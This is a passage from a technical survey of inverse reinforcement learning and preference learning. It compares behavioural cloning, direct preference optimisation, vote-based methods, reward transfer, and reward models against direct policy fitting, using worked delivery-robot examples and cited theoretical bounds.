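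The factor H² comes from early mistakes, which can take the learner to states where it has never trained. Swamy and colleagues therefore start the learner from the expert's states in some runs and from the ordinary starting states in others. With 25 demonstrations per task, this variant found good policies with fewer interactions than standard IRL in four of five simulated tasks.

Outside a simulator, it may be impossible to start from an expert's state. In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot that is learning a backflip and can't be started in mid-air. They first tried adding the expert's trajectories to the learner's stored experience. In one of four simulated movement tasks, this cut the training needed to reach 90% of the expert's performance from over 438 rounds to 207. In the tree, however, the learner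 would still have to try each path to find out that it is worthless. They mainly propose assuming a low value for any action that doesn't appear in the data. No demonstration in the tree goes right, so the learner goes left without exploring the other leaves.

### Copying the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning does not use a reward function. It treats each expert decision as a labelled example, with the state as the input and the action as the label, and picks the policy in a class Π that makes the demonstrations most likely. It needs no access to the environment.

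Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that if the expert is deterministic and belongs to Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cloned policy's loss after n trajectories is at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where returns lie between 0 and R. The proof looks at whole trajectories. Let ρ be the probability that the learner and the expert choose different actions somewhere along a trajectory. Up to their first disagreement they pass through the same states, so ρ is the same whichever of them is in control. The learner can lose at most R when they disagree, so its loss is at most Rρ. Maximum likelihood makes the learner's trajectories resemble the expert's. The squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, and ρ is at most four times this distance.

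A delivery robot with 1,000 states and four actions has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and the logarithm of that number is 1,386. With R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 after about 111,000 trajectories. A smaller policy class needs fewer trajectories. If the probability of each action is proportional to exp(θ · ψ(s, a)) for d known features ψ, the loss falls as Rd/n up to logarithmic factors, which is again linear in d. But here d counts features of the policy. Because the best action depends on what happens later, an expert who pursues a reward with three features doesn't necessarily have a policy with three features.

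Earlier analyses of cloning gave a loss that grows with the square of the horizon H when the reward at each step can be as large as 1, because one error leads to unfamiliar states and further errors. In Foster and colleagues' bound, R = H in this case, so the loss grows only linearly if the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If the policy has a separate table for each step, log |Π| is H times larger and the loss is quadratic again. Foster and colleagues also construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method loses at least on the order of H/n, even if it can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches.

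Cloning is less efficient when the expert randomises, as soft-optimal experts do. The loss then falls only as R√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) in the worst case.

A cloned policy also doesn't account for its own later mistakes. In an example from Swamy and colleagues, a robot has to stay in the top two of three rows, and the expert keeps to the middle. If the robot's second move sometimes slips down a row, its first move should be up. MMDP learns this because it tries out the remaining steps, whereas cloning copies the expert and goes straight ahead.

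### Direct preference optimisation

With comparisons, developers of language models usually fit a reward first and then train the model to maximise it, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, such as the model before this training. For a prompt x and a response y, the objective is

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the reference policy is uniform, the penalty amounts to an entropy bonus with weight λ. The best policy is

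π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/λ ) / Z(x),

where the normaliser Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which is impractical for a language model.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gets around this by reading the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + λ log Z(x).

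The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

P(y₁ preferred) = σ( λ log( π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − λ log( π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

The learner adjusts π to make the observed answers as likely as possible. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that this removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

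For example, the delivery robot's three courses can serve as three responses to one prompt, with returns of 0.2, 0 and 0. If the reference policy picks each course a third of the time and λ = 0.1, the best policy takes the carpet route with probability 0.787 and each of the others with probability 0.106. The scaled log-ratios are 0.086, −0.114 and −0.114. Each is the true return minus λ log Z, which is 0.114 here, so the differences between them equal the differences between the true returns.

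Skipping the separate reward model doesn't change the number of comparisons needed. Suppose the reward is w · φ(x, y) with d known features. The matching policies are proportional to π_ref exp(w · φ/λ), and substituting one into the formula above gives the same likelihood as a function of w as a separate reward model. Zhu and colleagues' bound of order d/ε² therefore applies to both methods. If the policy is more flexible than that, we have to estimate more from the same comparisons.

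A flexible policy can also move too far from the reference. When people compare each pair of responses only once, the likelihood keeps rising as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the other, whatever the value of λ. A separate reward model has a similar problem, but its designer can cap the reward so that the penalty keeps the policy near the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports results that match or beat those of existing methods with almost no tuning, but it leaves open how well the policy handles unfamiliar inputs compared with one trained on an explicit reward.

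### Preferences over sequences of actions

The cancellation relies on both responses answering the same prompt. In a task with many steps, two trajectories usually pass through different states, each with its own normaliser. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) addresses this by linking likelihoods to advantages. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), the amount by which it is better than behaving soft-optimally from that state. For a soft-optimal policy, the advantage equals λ log π(a|s). If people prefer the trajectory whose actions have the larger total advantage, then, without discounting,

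P(first preferred) = σ( λ Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) − λ Σₜ log π(a′ₜ|s′ₜ) ),

where the second sum runs over the other trajectory. The learner can again fit π directly.

This changes the model of how a person judges clips. In the two-room example, let moving have reward −1 and staying at the dock reward 1, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a negligible entropy bonus. A person in the hall who judges single steps by their reward prefers waiting, which earns 0, to moving to the dock, which earns −1. But moving is the right decision because waiting first reduces the return from 8 to 7.2, so moving has the higher advantage by 0.8. Which model fits better depends on whether people judge what happened in a clip or how sensible the actions were.

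The two models agree for whole trajectories in a deterministic environment. Soft-optimality gives

λ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

and adding this up over an episode leaves the return minus the value of the starting state. Trajectories with the same start therefore differ by the same amount in total advantage and in return.

Linear bounds for comparisons don't carry over automatically. With softmax policies, log π includes a log-normaliser for each state, and these terms cancel only if both trajectories pass through the same states. If they don't cancel, the loss need not be convex in the policy's parameters.

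### Finding the best action by vote

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) uses comparisons without fitting any likelihood. Its algorithm, BSAD, starts at the last step and works backwards. In each state, it compares two actions at a time. It runs M trajectories with each action, follows the policy it has already found for the remaining steps, and asks a person which batch has the higher average return. Once it has found an action for each state that reliably beats all the others, BSAD moves one step earlier. It explores without a reward to reach all the states often enough.

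The batches are necessary because a vote on single trajectories can pick the wrong action. Suppose the first action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and a reward of 0.9 otherwise, while the second always gives a reward of 1. The first action has the higher average reward, 1.81, but loses 90% of single comparisons.

| Trajectories per batch, M | Share of votes for the better action |
|---|---|
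| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 20 | 88% |

In a simulation with nearly the same set-up, BSAD settled on a suboptimal policy for M = 2 and M = 4 and found the optimal one with larger batches. In general, a batch of order D²/Δ² is enough, where D is the largest possible return and Δ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and any other. The number of episodes is then at most of order

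SA³H³D² log(1/δ) / (Δ²p²),

up to logarithmic factors. Here p describes the state that is hardest to reach, and is the highest probability with which any policy reaches it.

With S = 100, A = 4, H = 10, D = 10 and Δ = p = 0.1, this comes to about 6 × 10¹² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each question uses 20,000 episodes, so there are at most 3 × 10⁸ questions. In each one, the person compares the averages of two batches of 10,000 trajectories, and the analysis assumes they always pick the batch with the better average. Zhang and colleagues expect comparing batches to be no harder than comparing single trajectories as long as the batches are not too large, but batches of 10,000 clearly are too large.

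The BSAD paper concludes that learning from comparisons is almost no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from extra factors of A and H. The total is large partly because BSAD must find the exactly optimal policy. But the bound depends on the number of states however simple the reward is, so BSAD, unlike the method of Wang and colleagues, can't use fewer comparisons when the reward has only a few features.

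In exchange, BSAD allows the return to be any function of the trajectory, not just a sum of rewards, but it requires one deterministic policy to be optimal from every state and step. Zhang and colleagues note that without some such condition, learning can take on the order of Aᴴ samples. In their simulation, BSAD took 0.17 seconds per run, compared with 5.9 seconds for the method of Wang and colleagues, but the problem had only two steps.

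### The cost moves to the policy class

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove two equivalences between cloning from demonstrations and IRL with an entropy bonus. With unlimited data, IRL over any class of rewards is equivalent to maximum likelihood over the soft-optimal policies for those rewards. In deterministic environments, this also holds for any finite set of demonstrations. Conversely, maximum likelihood over any class of policies with bounded log-probabilities is equivalent to IRL over the rewards λ log π for the policies π in that class, and this holds for finite data even when the environment is random.

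The proof extends the sum of advantages to random environments. For a trajectory with return G that starts in s₁,

−λ Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = V(s₁) − G + Σₜ ( V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)] ).

Apart from the randomness of the starting state, maximum likelihood minimises the left side and IRL minimises V(s₁) − G. The last sum measures luck, meaning whether the environment moved the expert to better or worse states than expected. Luck averages out over unlimited data but not over a finite sample. With the reward λ log π, every state has value 0, so the last sum is zero and the two losses are identical.

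Behavioural cloning is therefore IRL with a reward class as large as the policy class. Rewards with three features give a three-parameter family of soft-optimal policies, whereas a free policy table with four actions in each of 1,000 states has 3,000 parameters. In a deterministic environment, if the policy class contains the expert's policy, the divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectories again approaches d/(2n), where d is now the number of policy parameters and n is the number of demonstrations. Reducing this divergence to 0.01 takes about 150 demonstrations for the three-parameter family and up to 150,000 for the table.

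To use the small family, the learner has to identify which policies belong to it. This requires the transition probabilities and means solving the soft-optimal control problem for each candidate w, as in the inner loop. In a multi-step task, the learner can therefore save demonstrations or computation, but not both.

Direct preference optimisation avoids this choice because it treats a whole response as a single action. There are no later states to account for, so the best policy for a given reward has a closed form. The matching policy family has as few parameters as the reward, and the learner can find it without solving a control problem. In practice, however, developers train all of the language model's parameters rather than d known weights.

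### Comparing policies under a wrong reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the reward λ log π, where π is the expert's policy, gives the correct difference in return between any two policies if the transition probabilities and discount factor stay fixed. The proof assumes that the expert is soft-optimal and takes every action with positive probability. The true reward and log π (with λ = 1) then differ only by potential shaping, which doesn't affect comparisons between policies from the same start.

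In this example, the two-room expert chooses the better action 90% of the time in either room, and the true weights are m = 1.16 and c = 2.31. The table shows three courses that start in the hall.

| Course | Return under the true reward | Return under log π |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the dock and stay | 21.97 | −1.05 |
| Move back and forth | 11.56 | −11.46 |
| Stay in the hall | 0 | −23.03 |

The columns differ by 23.03 in every row. A learner can therefore clone the expert, use the logarithm of the cloned policy as a reward, and correctly conclude that it is best to always go to the dock and stay. It outperforms the expert, who makes mistakes, without finding m or c. If the discount factor changes to 0.5, the comparison is no longer exact. The advantage of the first course over the third becomes 3.47 under the true reward and 4.39 under log π.

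The theorem removes the ambiguity between rewards but not the sampling error, because the logarithm of a small probability is hard to estimate. For the expert who almost never enters the crowd, the typical error in log π for entering it is about 0.33 after 10,000 demonstrations, the same as the error in the crowd weight when the learner recovers the reward explicitly. Comparing policies also requires knowing the environment, and finding the best policy still requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, though only once.

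The same paper also recovers an explicit reward without an inner loop. If we know the average reward in each state under some reference policy, for instance because doing nothing is worth 0, only one shaping of log π matches those averages. The learner can find it by estimating the reference policy's value function. This is a linear problem and doesn't require searching for an optimal policy.

### The alignment dimension

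A learner may succeed even when recovering the reward is impossible. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a learner that must pick a good response to a prompt from k candidates. A reference policy generates the candidates independently, and each is good with probability at least q. The reward function, which belongs to a known class, is 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones. In training, the learner sees prompts with k responses each, all correctly labeled.

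Whether this is possible depends on the alignment dimension of the reward class. The definition uses triples, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one of which is named the winner. The alignment dimension is the largest n for which there is a set of n triples where, for every choice of winners, the class contains a reward that makes all the winners good and all the losers bad. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the learner can succeed with a finite number of samples if and only if this dimension is finite.

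An example with an infinite set of prompts, each with two possible responses, illustrates the difference from reward recovery. The first response is always good. The second is good for some prompts and bad for others, without any pattern, so no finite sample reveals its reward for new prompts. Yet the alignment dimension is 0 and the learner needs no training data. The learner picks the first response if it is among the k candidates. Otherwise every candidate is the second response, which must be good if any candidate is. A large enough k makes at least one good candidate likely. A learner that first fits a reward to the data may wrongly guess that the second response is good for a new prompt and pick it.

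In another example, responses have a fixed order, and those up to an unknown cutoff are good. Picking the earliest response always works, but any learned reward with only the values 0 and 1 can fail. A score that decreases along the order would also work, so the example doesn't rule out learning a score and maximising it. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether real-valued scores are enough in general.

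Their own method learns to compare two responses and then runs a tournament among the k candidates. If the comparisons between good and bad responses are all correct, every good response beats every bad one. With B bad responses, a good one has at least B wins and a bad one has at most B − 1, so the overall winner is good. To pick a good response with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough to have k ≥ ln(2/ε)/q candidates and a number of training prompts of order

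k²(n + log(1/δ)) / ε,

up to logarithmic factors, where n is now the alignment dimension. For q = 0.2, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and n = 10, this means 15 candidates and about 29,000 prompts, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method uses only one random pair of responses from each training prompt, so there may be room for improvement.

If scores are linear in d features, the alignment dimension is at most d. Suppose a response is good when w · φ(x, y) reaches a threshold that can differ between prompts. In each triple, the winner must score higher than the loser, so w must have a positive dot product with the winner's features minus the loser's. All 2ⁿ combinations of signs are possible only if the n difference vectors are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d. For fixed k, ε and δ, the number of prompts needed therefore grows at most linearly with d, up to logarithmic factors, even if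 the thresholds follow no pattern and the learner could never recover them all.

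## What a recovered reward buys and when learning it is cheaper

The main reason to recover a reward is that a learner can use it to compute a new policy when the environment changes, whereas the expert's policy is fitted to the environment in which it was demonstrated. Learning a reward can also take fewer samples than learning a policy directly, if the reward is simpler.

### When a door closes

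Suppose the delivery robot's building also has a door that leads straight to the recipient, without crossing carpet or passing anyone. The route through the door has a return of 0.6, so an optimal technician always takes it. The table compares three sets of weights for carpet, people and delivery.

| Weights | Door | Carpet | Crowded hall | Staying | Best course with the door locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
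| (−0.1, −0.3, 0.6), the true ones | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Over the carpet |
| (−0.3, −0.1, 0.6) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Through the hall |
| (−0.3, −0.4, 0.6) | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | Stay at the start |

All three rewards produce the same behaviour while the door is open, but three different behaviours once it is locked. A cloned policy doesn't help then, because in front of the door it still outputs the action of going through, and the demonstrations contain no actions for the states along the other routes.

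However, a reward only helps if the data identify the right one, and an optimal technician's demonstrations fit all three rewards. A soft-optimal technician's demonstrations are more informative. If λ = 0.1, the technician takes the carpet in 1.8% of demonstrations and the hall in 0.24%. The returns of these two routes differ by 0.2, and estimating that difference with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 1,900 demonstrations. If we lock the door before the technician starts, they take the carpet 79% of the time and the hall 11%, and 43 demonstrations give the same standard error.

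### What transfer requires

A learned reward doesn't have to be accurate everywhere to be useful in a new environment. Let J(π; r) be the return of policy π under reward r. Suppose that the learned reward r̂ never exceeds the true reward r, and that for some good policy π it underestimates the return by at most ε. If π̂ is optimal for r̂, then

J(π̂; r) ≥ J(π̂; r̂) ≥ J(π; r̂) ≥ J(π; r) − ε,

so π̂ loses at most ε more than π does. Zhao and colleagues prove a result of this kind, which is why their algorithms lower each reward to allow for estimation error.

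The same inequalities hold in an environment where the expert never acted, but the learned reward must then be accurate wherever some good policy for that environment goes. Zhao and colleagues extend both RLP and RLE to this setting and give guarantees for target environments that are similar enough to the source. Some condition like this is unavoidable. For example, if every recorded trajectory goes through the door, the data contain no information about the carpet route, which is the best one after the door is locked.

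### Choosing where to observe the expert

In the example, one demonstration with the door locked is about as informative as 44 with it open. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner exploit such differences. The learner has a finite set of environments that share one linear reward but differ in their transition probabilities or starting states. In each of n rounds, it picks an environment and observes m trajectories from a soft-optimal expert. It aims to find a reward whose soft-optimal policy loses little in every environment of the set. This approach makes sense when the environment is easy to change and demonstrations are hard to collect, as in a robotics lab that can move objects or change their mass.

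The choice depends on the curvature matrix K, which describes how strongly demonstrations constrain the weights in each direction. Let K_P be this matrix for environment P, and let K₁, …, K_k be the matrices for the environments chosen so far. The information gain of P is

gain(P) = max over v of vᵀK_P v / vᵀ(K₁ + … + K_k)v,

where v ranges over the directions that at least one environment in the set reveals. The gain is large if behaviour in P depends on a combination of weights about which the learner knows little. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in P is at most the gain times the squared radius of a confidence region for the weights. The learner therefore goes next to the environment with the largest estimated gain.

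After a warm-up phase, the loss in every environment of the set is at most of order

d⋆ d_U / (nm),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent directions that the environments jointly reveal, which is at most d, and d⋆ is again an effective dimension. In deterministic environments d⋆ = λd_U, so bringing the loss below ε takes on the order of λd_U²/ε trajectories. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 trajectories for ten directions and 100,000 for a hundred, ignoring constants and logarithms. The requirement is quadratic in the dimension and doesn't depend on the number of environments. For a learner that simply visits the environments in turn, the same analysis gives a bound with the number of environments in place of d_U. Active choice therefore improves the guarantee only when there are more environments than directions.

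The number of environments does affect the warm-up, in which the learner cycles through all of them until its estimate is good enough to guide the choice among them. With ten directions, a horizon of 10, feature vectors of length at most 1, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and one trajectory per round, the theory would require a warm-up of more than 20 million demonstrations in a deterministic environment, even if each were as informative as possible.

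Villin and colleagues used 100 demonstrations and set the warm-up to a third of that. They generated sets of ten random environments with 20 states and five actions each. The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 environments the learner had not seen, averaged over 20 runs. In the evenly diverse sets, rewards transfer about equally badly between any two environments, while in the unevenly diverse sets some pairs are much closer than others.

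| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one fixed environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the evenly diverse sets, nearly all of the improvement comes from observing the expert in more than one environment, and choosing the environments well adds little. Choosing matters more in the unevenly diverse sets. In the last two rows, a reward learned in a single environment did worse in new environments than a cloned policy, which is evidence against the simple claim that rewards transfer and policies don't. The theory for unseen environments also includes an error that remains however many demonstrations there are, because it comes from directions that can't be observed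 in any of the training environments.

The largest saving was in a set of 100 random mazes. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations there to match what visiting the mazes in turn achieved with 100, though the guarantee doesn't cover active choice without a warm-up. The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable cells have the same reward.

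All the experiments used small environments with known features, and the theory assumes that the learner knows λ. If the assumed λ is wrong, the guarantee has an additional error term.

### Picking one reward from the feasible set

When no further observations are possible, the learner has to choose among the rewards still consistent with its data. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* makes averaging these rewards a general rule. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy that is optimal under the average of a set of rewards, called the centroid, has the smallest average loss over that set.

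The feasible set is unbounded, so the centroid has to be taken over a bounded part of it. Limiting every entry of the reward table to between −1 and 1 makes some policies optimal for more rewards than others. The paper instead limits the state values and the gaps between actions, which gives every deterministic policy the same weight in the original environment. For an optimal expert, the rescaled centroid is then 1 for the expert's action in each state they visit and 0 for any other action there. In unvisited states, the algorithm gives every action 1/A. For a soft-optimal expert who visits every state, the centroid is log π.

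Estimating these rewards takes little data because they don't involve the transition probabilities. Suppose a deterministic expert visits 100 states, and the rarest of them appears in 10% of trajectories. With δ = 0.05, 76 trajectories are enough to obtain the centroid exactly, provided each is at least as long as the number of states. For a soft-optimal expert, the bound is about 34 million trajectories with 100 states, four actions, a smallest action probability of 0.05 and an error of 0.1 in each entry.

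In the original environment, planning with the centroid gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward. After the door is locked, however, the robot will keep trying it forever, just as the cloned policy would. The technician went through the door from the state in front of it, so the robot receives 1, the highest reward in the table, for each attempt. In the paper's simulations, on a 10 by 10 grid where the arrow actions' directions were reversed, the resulting policies also tended to replay the expert's actions. Although averaging treats all policies equally, it can't supply the missing preference between carpet and crowd.

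### A reward simpler than its policy

Even when the environment stays the same, learning a reward can take less data than learning a policy. Developers of language models often get better results when they fit a reward model to comparisons and train the policy against it than when they fit the policy to the comparisons directly. This is puzzling, because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons did. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two approaches give the same policy on any dataset if optimisation is exact and the reward class contains precisely the log-probabilities of the policies in the policy class. The theorem leaves out the reference policy, and a version that includes it needs further assumptions.

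They then tested for the difference by training Pythia language models to summarise texts. To rule out differences between optimisers, they used direct preference optimisation for both approaches. In the indirect version, they trained a reward model on the comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the current policy, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new comparison. With GPT-4o as the judge, the indirect version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across the dataset sizes they tested.

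Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of training prompts for the indirect version barely helped, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from having more samples to optimise on. It also persisted when all the comparisons came from a narrow range of summaries. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer samples. If so, fitting the reward first limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

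This explanation predicts that the gap will close when the reward is no simpler than the policy. In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, which makes the policy simple, and the gap shrank to about one point. In another, the reward was the overlap with a human-written reference summary, so an accurate reward model would have to store the references, and the gap disappeared. Reward models much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones did. These tests support the explanation, but they also changed the tasks in other ways, and none measured how complex the reward or the policy was.

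### Sparse rewards

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that direct preference optimisation and learning a separate reward model can need different numbers of comparisons. The two methods need equally many in the plain linear model, so Shi, Song and colleagues study responses of two tokens (words or parts of words) and assume that the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features.

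A separate reward model has to estimate these k weights. A policy has to pick the first token with an eye to what can follow it, so its parameters combine the reward with the soft value of the remaining choice:

(parameters for the first token) = (sparse reward weights) + (weights of the future value).

In the construction, the future value depends on all the features, so the sum is no longer sparse. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error in predicting differences in return is at most of order k log(d)/n, while the error for direct preference optimisation is at least of order d/n, whatever estimator one uses. With d = 1,000 and k = 5, the reward model needs about 1/29 as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants.

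This separation has three limits. The analysis fixes the weights for the second token in advance. The lower bound for direct preference optimisation applies only when n is at least of order d², which is a million comparisons here. And the estimator that achieves k log d/n has to find the best of about 8 × 10¹² sets of k features in this example. A practical estimator, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, has a bound of order √(k log d/n). At a million comparisons this is 0.006, compared with 0.001 for d/n. The theorem therefore doesn't prove an advantage for an efficiently computable reward model.

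The sparsity of real rewards also matters. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. At that sparsity, with d = 1,000, k log d is only two to three and a half times smaller than d.

They also trained the language model GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of which answer was better or safer. A separate reward model predicted preferences better than the reward implicit in direct preference optimisation, especially with few comparisons. The direction of this result agrees with the theory, but the experiment used one small model and three runs per setting, and it didn't vary d or k.

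### When the advantage reverses

A separate reward model can also make the result worse. Suppose the delivery robot's reward model has only the delivery feature, so it gives the carpet route and the crowded hall the same return. Even when fitted to unlimited comparisons among the three original courses, the model puts that return at about 0.1, although the true returns are 0.2 and 0. With a uniform reference policy and λ = 0.1, the robot then takes the carpet 42% of the time. With direct preference optimisation and a free probability for each course, it takes the carpet 79% of the time, which is the correct frequency.

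Shi and colleagues work out the general pattern for unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy class contains the best policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No difference |
| Yes | No | Separate reward model |
| No | Yes | Direct preference optimisation |
| No | No | Either |

In the second and third rows, the better method always does at least as well as the other, and in some problems it does strictly better. A separate reward model helps a restricted policy because the second stage maximises return within the policy class. Direct preference optimisation instead uses some of the policy's limited flexibility to match people's answers about responses it should avoid anyway. Collecting fresh comparisons from the current policy doesn't always fix this. If the reward and policy classes are both too small but match exactly, the two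 methods again give equally good policies. In some of these problems, fresh comparisons let direct preference optimisation do better.

To test this, Shi and colleagues used an existing reward model as the true reward and restricted the learners. When they froze half of the policy's layers, training against the true reward did better than direct preference optimisation. When they instead trained only the last part of a reward model, direct preference optimisation did better, whether or not they also restricted the policy.

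### Reading and editing a reward

People can also examine an explicit reward. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods such as direct preference optimisation store people's preferences in the policy's parameters, so nobody can reuse them for another model or correct them without retraining. They propose learning the reward separately from any policy, auditing it with adversarial tests, and repairing the faults that human reviewers confirm. They illustrate the proposal with a toy example but do not evaluate a system. They also concede that deep reward models, which generalise best, are hard to edit because a local change can damage what the model has learned elsewhere.

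Inspecting a recovered reward clearly helps when it has only a few named features. Someone who reads the weights can spot a mistake that no test in the original building would reveal, such as the positive weight for carpet. They can then correct it before the robot moves to another building.

The entries in a full reward table can mislead, because the same behaviour is compatible with many tables. In the two-room example, potential shaping turned a reward of 1 for staying at the dock into 9 for arriving there, 0 for staying and −10 for leaving. To make the robot stop valuing the dock, an engineer should keep the 9 and change the reward for staying from 0 to −1, which is hard to guess from the table. If the engineer made the more obvious edit and replaced the 9 with 0, a robot at the dock would still lose 10 by leaving, so it would refuse to fetch a parcel worth 5 from the hall.

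The reward that Malomgré and Simoens propose scores how closely a state resembles the expert's data, so, like the centroid, it records where experts go but not why they go there. Their safeguards include running regression tests against known good behaviour before accepting an edit. Such tests would catch the faulty edit to the dock reward only if they included a case where the robot should leave the dock.
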